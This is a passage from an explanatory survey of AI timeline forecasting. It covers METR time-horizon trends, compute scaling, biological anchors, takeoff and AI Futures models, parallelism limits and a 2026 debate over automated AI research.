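The doubling time also depends on the tasks used to measure it. With METR's older task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The newer set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

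Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Predictions on held-out data improved when they let task difficulty follow a curve instead of rising steadily with the logarithm of task length. Difficulty hardly changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

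### From benchmarks to real work

Time horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

Even in software, everyday work is harder for models than benchmark tasks are. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models handled tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

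This comparison is rough because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and because the benchmark horizons are extrapolations. Part of the gap, possibly much of it, comes from whose time is used to measure a task's length. METR's contractors are new to each task, while an expert who already knows the project may finish up to ten times faster, so the same task counts as shorter when measured by the expert's time.

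### Does ten times the compute mean five times the task length?

Several people have tried to link time horizons directly to training compute. An informal analysis, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, combined METR's horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead compared models of different sizes within two families, so that the training methods stayed nearly the same.

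| Models compared | Exponent of compute | Task length for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Models from several developers | 0.694 | 4.9× |
| Four GPT models | 0.509 | 3.2× |
| Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, 30 data points | 0.454 | 2.8× |

The first two estimates probably overstate the effect of compute alone. Newer models usually had both more compute and better methods, but the informal analysis attributes the whole gain to compute. For example, Qwen2-72B used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but could do much longer tasks. Release date predicted task length better than compute did. The sample left out o1, o3 and other important models because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

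The third estimate also has weaknesses. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and measured those of the Llama models directly but less carefully than METR usually does. Task length also levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This may be partly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less data per parameter than would be best. Adjusting for this reduced the levelling off but didn't remove it. If Nguyen and Fithian are right about difficulty, an exponent estimated from models with horizons of a few minutes will also be too high for longer tasks.

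Whitfill and colleagues relate the growth rates as follows:

growth of task length = exponent × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiplier. With the paper's exponent, fivefold yearly growth in training compute would by itself increase task length 2.1-fold a year. To match the 3.6-fold yearly growth in task length since 2019, efficiency would also have to improve about 3.4-fold a year, which is close to the paper's estimate of 3.5-fold and within the range in the previous section.

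The same calculation gives a 14-fold yearly efficiency gain for models since 2023 and more than 100-fold for those since 2024. The second figure is higher than any estimate in the previous section. Either the exponent has risen or longer tasks now depend on something that training compute doesn't measure.

### Progress sped up while compute growth stayed the same

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows the same change. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. For training compute, it reports a single growth rate of fivefold a year since 2020.

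When scores were rising 6 points a year, each tenfold increase in compute brought 8.6 points. A forecaster using that relationship in September 2024 would have predicted a rise of 12 points over the next two years instead of about 28. Undisclosed training runs are unlikely to explain the difference, because compute would have to grow about 43-fold a year to add 14 points a year on its own at the old rate.

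Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures by fitting several curves to early data and checking them against later results. Progress had sped up on the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Overall, the data were best described by giving reasoning models a separate line, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

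Reinforcement learning has the most direct evidence in its favour. The three Claude Sonnet versions in the section on reinforcement learning improved with almost no change in pretraining loss, so lower loss doesn't explain their gains. Reinforcement learning does count towards training compute, but a FLOP of it may add more or less ability than a FLOP of pretraining. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute and can't keep growing so fast. Epoch AI's index showed no such slowdown by November 2026.

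Reasoning models also use more computation each time they answer, which training compute doesn't include. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning because developers expanded both within the same few months.

Better data probably helped too, but it would explain the acceleration only if data began to improve faster around 2024, which none of these studies tested. Reasoning models may not be the whole explanation either, because Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, months before the first reasoning models came out. The exact date is weak evidence, though, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

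The choice of benchmarks may exaggerate the change. The three measures that show faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on. The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning caused most of the acceleration, and that progress on work that is harder to check has sped up less.

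### Anthropic's faster progress since October 2025

Progress in Anthropic's models has since accelerated again. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the results of METR's 11-week study of the company's internal data. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI.

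Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also warned that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, or may look too large because Anthropic understated its earlier progress.

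Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's estimate gives AI too much credit. When AI makes researchers more productive, the company has reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The company would need about 3.5 times as much labour to double the rate of progress through labour alone. If research compute also doubles, twice the labour is enough. This correction lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

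A company's total research compute may therefore predict progress better than the compute of its largest training run. Whitfill and colleagues used that total for their forecasts, and found that OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. But because both grew steadily over the same years, we can't tell from these trends how much one depends on the other.

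## How do forecasters turn compute trends into dates?

Forecasters usually estimate how much effective compute a capability needs, project how much the leading developer will have each year, and read off the date when the two lines cross. With steady growth, the calculation is

years to wait = log(effective compute needed / effective compute today) / log(yearly growth)

Suppose a capability needs a million times the effective compute of today's best model. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A million is 10^6 and 15 is about 10^1.18, so the wait is 6/1.18, or 5.1 years. Counting from December 2026, the date is early 2032. If training compute only doubles each year and efficiency grows 2.5-fold, effective compute grows 5-fold a year and the date moves to mid-2035. The table adds a case in which growth slows after two years.

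| Effective compute needed, relative to today | 15-fold growth | 15-fold for two years, then 5-fold | 5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000× | 2.6 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 1,000,000× | 5.1 years | 7.2 years | 8.6 years |
| 1,000,000,000× | 7.7 years | 11.5 years | 12.9 years |

A slowdown that starts in two years hardly affects the nearest milestone but delays the furthest one by almost four years. In the table, getting the compute requirement wrong by a factor of 1,000 shifts the forecast date by 2.6 years at the fast rate and 4.3 years at the slow one. Nobody can measure the requirement before someone builds the system, and the main methods differ mostly in how they guess it.

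### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, uses biology to guess how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI). Such AI would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra spread 90% of the probability over six estimates of the compute needed with 2020 methods, and kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

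| Anchor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Computation in a human brain from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short tasks | 20% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium tasks | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long tasks | 15% |
| Network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Computation in all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

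For the neural networks, task length multiplies the compute needed:

training compute = FLOP per second of thinking × task length in seconds × number of examples

Task length here means how much experience the model has to process before one can tell whether a change to its parameters helped. With round numbers of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and 10¹⁴ examples, training takes about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP for a 32-second task, 3 × 10³⁴ for a nine-hour task and 3 × 10³⁷ for a one-year task. These lengths are the midpoints of Cotra's short, medium and long ranges.

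Cotra's task length differs from METR's time horizon, which describes the tasks that a finished model can do. A model that gets most of its feedback on short tasks may still manage long ones, and the multiplier would then be too large. Cotra left this question open, and it accounts for a millionfold range in the answer.

On the supply side, Cotra assumed that compute per dollar would double about every two and a half years, that efficiency would double every two to three years, and that spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years. Together, these rates imply growth of only about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. The median date was about 2050, and Cotra moved it to about 2040 in 2022.

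The forecast date is still too far away to test, but its inputs can already be checked. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, and most estimates of efficiency growth are well above Cotra's. The step from medium to long tasks takes 7.5 years at 2.5-fold growth a year, compared with 2.6 years at 15-fold growth. GPT-4 provides a partial test of the lowest anchor. It used about 20 times the computation of a human brain's development and did not transform the world, which supports the low weight Cotra gave that anchor.

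### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's *The Direct Approach* (2023) uses scaling laws, rather than comparisons with the brain, to estimate how much compute a model needs before even an ideal judge can't tell its writing from a person's over the length of, say, a scientific paper. A model that can write such a paper could presumably also do the work that goes into it.

The link to compute is the part of the loss that better prediction could remove, which is the loss minus E in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Each token gives the judge that much evidence on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. A judge who starts with no opinion and wants to be 90% sure therefore needs about

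tokens = ln 9 / (loss − E)

If the removable loss is 0.01 per token, the judge needs 220 tokens to tell the model's text from human text. For the judge to need 2,200 tokens, the removable loss must fall to 0.001. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, this part of the loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15, so making the judge need ten times as much text takes about three million times the compute. Human judges are worse than ideal ones, so Epoch AI adjusts for this with a further guessed factor.

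The method, combined with projections of spending, hardware and efficiency, gave a median date in the 2030s. Epoch AI presented the compute requirement as an upper limit, because a developer may find a way to automate work that takes less compute than perfect imitation. Reinforcement learning may be one, since it rewards a model for solving the task whether or not its text looks human.

For long texts, the calculation depends on a tiny difference between the loss and E, and researchers don't know E precisely. Schaipp's fit to language-model training gave an E of about zero, which would make the removable loss far larger, and therefore the requirement too.

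### Davidson's takeoff model

In both methods, effective compute grows independently of AI. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) lets AI contribute to that growth. Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, assumed that AI able to do every cognitive task would need about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 methods, and that AI able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value, would need 10,000 times less.

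As AI takes over more tasks, companies invest more in it and use it for research on chips and software, so the last part of the gap closes faster. At a constant growth rate of 15-fold a year, a 10,000-fold gap takes 3.4 years to close. If AI research assistants doubled the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, to 225-fold a year, closing it would take 1.7 years. In the full model, AI took a median of about three years to go from a fifth of tasks to all of them, and the median date for reaching all of them was in the early 2040s.

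### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's current forecasts come from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which it published on the last day of that year. The first milestone is an Automated Coder, AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it. The model works like this:

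1. A trend in METR's time horizon shows how fast effective compute is growing, and the forecaster chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder needs.
2. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.
3. Coding work by people and AI combines with compute for experiments to determine how much experimentation the company gets done.
4. The result is multiplied by "research taste", the ability to pick experiments worth running, which AI also improves.
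5. All this raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the one behind *AI 2027*, largely because it assumes a smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

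New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons seen since 2024, so both forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from an 80% time horizon of three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. The lower requirement is a judgement about what an Automated Coder needs, and no benchmark can confirm it yet.

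METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, criticises this dependence. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, one of which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Kwa found that changing that parameter could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

The group accepted much of this criticism. In August 2026, AI Futures Project conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the uplift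 minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

log₂(19/1) × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date is November 2027. But even today's uplift is uncertain. The geometric mean of the answers in Anthropic's April survey was 4, while METR measured only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study. METR warned that its figures were probably too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

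All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people guessed the inputs for all three. They tried to guess the inputs before looking at the results, but they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

### Earlier dates and what happened

The published medians are for different milestones, so the table mainly shows how far apart the methods are and how much their dates have changed.

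| Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | about 2050 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | about 2040 |
| The Direct Approach, 2023 | Transformative AI | 2030s |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI able to do all cognitive tasks | early 2040s |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | early 2032 |
| Kwa, February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 |
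| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2030 |

Over the long run the dates have moved earlier, but not steadily. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for more general AI was 2028 as of April 2025, the end of 2029 as of that August, and December 2030 as of January 2026. Three months later, the median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved earlier by about a year and a half.

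*AI 2027* can be checked more directly because it made predictions month by month. In April 2026 the group judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August it raised its estimate to 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's speed, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario also predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, but the group has seen no sign of that.

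The pace looks much slower when the comparison uses ordinary work. Naam calculates that the original scenario's figure for the length of real research tasks that AI can do at 80% success is more than 100 times too high. Part of that gap comes from measuring tasks by how long they take experts instead of newcomers, but that can't explain why OpenAI's 80% task length also grew much more slowly between June and October than in the scenario.

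### What happens if compute growth slows

Growth in compute probably can't stay at its present rate for long, since run length and companies' shares of the world's chips both have ceilings. Whitfill and colleagues worked out how much a slowdown would delay the growth of time horizons. Their derivation goes as follows:

1. Time horizon depends only on training compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor A.
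2. Efficiency improves through experiments, and the only input to experiments is compute. With E for experimental compute, the yearly gain in A is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find.
3. After a short adjustment, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. While compute grows this fast, half of the adjustment takes only months.
4. Training and experiments keep constant shares of the company's research compute, so C and E grow at the same rate.
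5. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and research compute both grew at constant rates. This is possible only if the exponent that links time horizon to training compute was also constant.

The result is

growth of time horizon = exponent × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

All growth rates here are logarithmic. If the first two terms stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons, because slower compute growth also means fewer experiments and slower efficiency gains. A forecaster who assumed that only hardware growth slowed, while efficiency kept growing as before, would predict a shorter delay.

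For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 5.3 hours in late 2025. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take five more doublings. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, that would take just under three years. If compute growth halved immediately, it would take nearly six.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030 and assumed that growth then stays at its 2029–2030 rate. On that path, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and then slows.

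| Milestone | Effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One week at 50% success | 2 years later |
| One month at 50% success | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One month at 80% success | 7 years later |

Harder milestones are delayed more, as the table at the start of this section shows, because more of the growth they need falls in the slow period. The delays also get longer if each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the one before. The data from the Llama and Qwen models show slight signs of such diminishing returns, which would delay the one-week milestone by seven years instead of two.

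The weakest step is the assumption that experiments need only compute. It implies that more or faster researchers, human or AI, can't speed up progress, which rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI ever faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their forecast holds only until such a process begins. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. With estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could change it much more, because their number can grow far faster than a company's staff.

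The old trend may also be the wrong starting point. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 2 hours in April 2025. With a doubling time of seven months, the best model a year later would have reached about 6.6 hours, but METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If so, both dates would be too late, though the size of the delay might still be about right.

### Where parallelism enters

Effective compute does not account for sequential dependence, so a forecast based on it can imply a training run that no cluster could finish in time. Davidson's requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP is 50,000 times the latency wall, which is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP for a three-month run. Better methods would have to reduce the requirement by that factor before anyone could complete the run in three months. At a threefold reduction per year, that would take about ten years.

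Long tasks raise a similar problem. In Cotra's formula, a one-year task differs from a nine-hour one only in requiring more FLOP. But if a model works 100 times as fast as a person, each rollout of a one-year task takes 3.65 days. If each update must wait for a new rollout, 1,000 updates take ten years, however many chips the developer has. Asynchronous training could reduce that to little more than a year if rollouts may be up to eight updates old.

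Some forecasting models do include a limit on parallelism, though they apply it to research and not to training. A thousand researchers don't make discoveries a thousand times as fast as one, because they duplicate one another's work and have to wait for one another's results. Modellers represent this with an exponent λ below 1. If speed stands outside the exponent, since a faster thinker doesn't have to share the work with anyone, the formula is

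effective research labour = speed × copies^λ

Davidson's central value for the exponent was 0.7, and the AI Futures Model uses about 0.5 for coding. The table shows three AI workforces that do the same total amount of thinking.

| Copies | Speed relative to a person | Effective labour, λ = 0.7 | Effective labour, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1× | 631 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10× | 1,259 | 316 |
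| 100 | 100× | 2,512 | 1,000 |

With an exponent of 0.5, a hundred fast copies get as much done as a million slow ones. Extra chips mostly add copies rather than make each copy faster, so a forecast that converts a growing stock of chips directly into faster research overstates the speed-up unless individual copies also get faster.

Kwa's model contains a different limit, taken from Amdahl's law. It has eight parameters and assumes that people do all the tasks AI can't, so if AI has taken over a share f of the research tasks, research labour is multiplied by 1/(1 − f). At 50% automation that is 2, and at 99% it is 100. The yearly gain in software efficiency S is then proportional to

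(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

where L is human labour and C is compute. With α = 0.2 and ζ = 0.7, which fit METR's ranges, 100 times the labour multiplies research output by only 2.5, while ten times the compute multiplies it by 5.

Even so, the median simulation reached 99% automation in 2032, with compute growth slowing after 2029. By 2035, research output was 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. Two parameters mattered much more than the rest: how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That is a strong claim to base on a model that was built in about 15 hours with guessed inputs and can't be tested on the past, because AI did little AI research before 2025.

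The August revision of the AI Futures Model added training time to the forecast. A company has to train a new model before a better algorithm can improve its AI, but earlier versions treated the improvement as immediate. If a training run takes three months, AI researchers can work with at most four new generations of models a year, no matter how many copies are running. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, also made a quarter of the simulations take at least six months to get from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts, to allow for sequential bottlenecks that nobody has thought of.

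### The disagreement of November 2026

On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

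The main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In about two years, AI went from failing at school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem, without showing much ability to ask deep questions or found new fields. Patel argues that AI research needs those abilities even less than mathematics does. Companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient, which they can test by experiment. On this view, a persistent system that combines known ideas and checks each one can make a lot of progress.

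Two weeks later Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who calculated the latency wall and is now at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Both thought the gap between their probabilities was fairly small and said that society needs a plan in either case.

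Erdil traces the disagreement to the software-only singularity, the idea that better AI researchers could make ten years of progress in six months with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence. Kokotajlo expects the feedback to be strong once research is automated, and expects weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly.

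The formula from Whitfill and colleagues shows what the answer depends on. If compute is fixed and AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, progress speeds up only when

labour's share of research × λ/β > 1

For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates of 0.67 for labour's share and 0.95 for λ/β. The product is 0.64, so each round of improvement would bring a smaller proportional gain than the last, and the process would gradually die out. If experiments needed no compute, labour's share would be 1 and the product would be 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. These are rough estimates for one company, and small errors could put the second product above 1.

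The calculation also treats better AI as more labour of the same quality, but a smarter AI might choose better experiments and need fewer of them. The AI Futures Model includes this effect. With Lifland's original parameters, better research taste alone was enough to produce runaway progress in 38% of simulations.

Early and late forecasts also differ in how far they assume success on checkable tasks carries over to the rest of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. But they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. By Amdahl's law, the tasks that AI does worst would limit the overall speed-up. Kokotajlo and Patel expect these gaps to close soon, and the rapid rise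 since March is evidence for their view.

Some critics doubt that the measures of success are good enough. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points to measures that don't depend on any one method, such as the loss on unseen text or how quickly a model masters a new video game. The objection that data will be a bottleneck is harder to dismiss. Patel argues that machine-learning researchers with no other expertise have made most of the gains in pretraining data, through better filtering and synthetic text, so AI could do the same. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* replies that this works best for code and mathematics, where a program can check the results, and that other fields will probably need methods that learn from far less data.

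METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled supports the earlier dates, since faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra, who now works at METR, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". But research compute was growing fast during the doubling, so it doesn't show what AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips. In work summarised in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of progress has required more resources than the one before, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

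Events in 2027 should settle some of the disagreement. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil predicts robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam.
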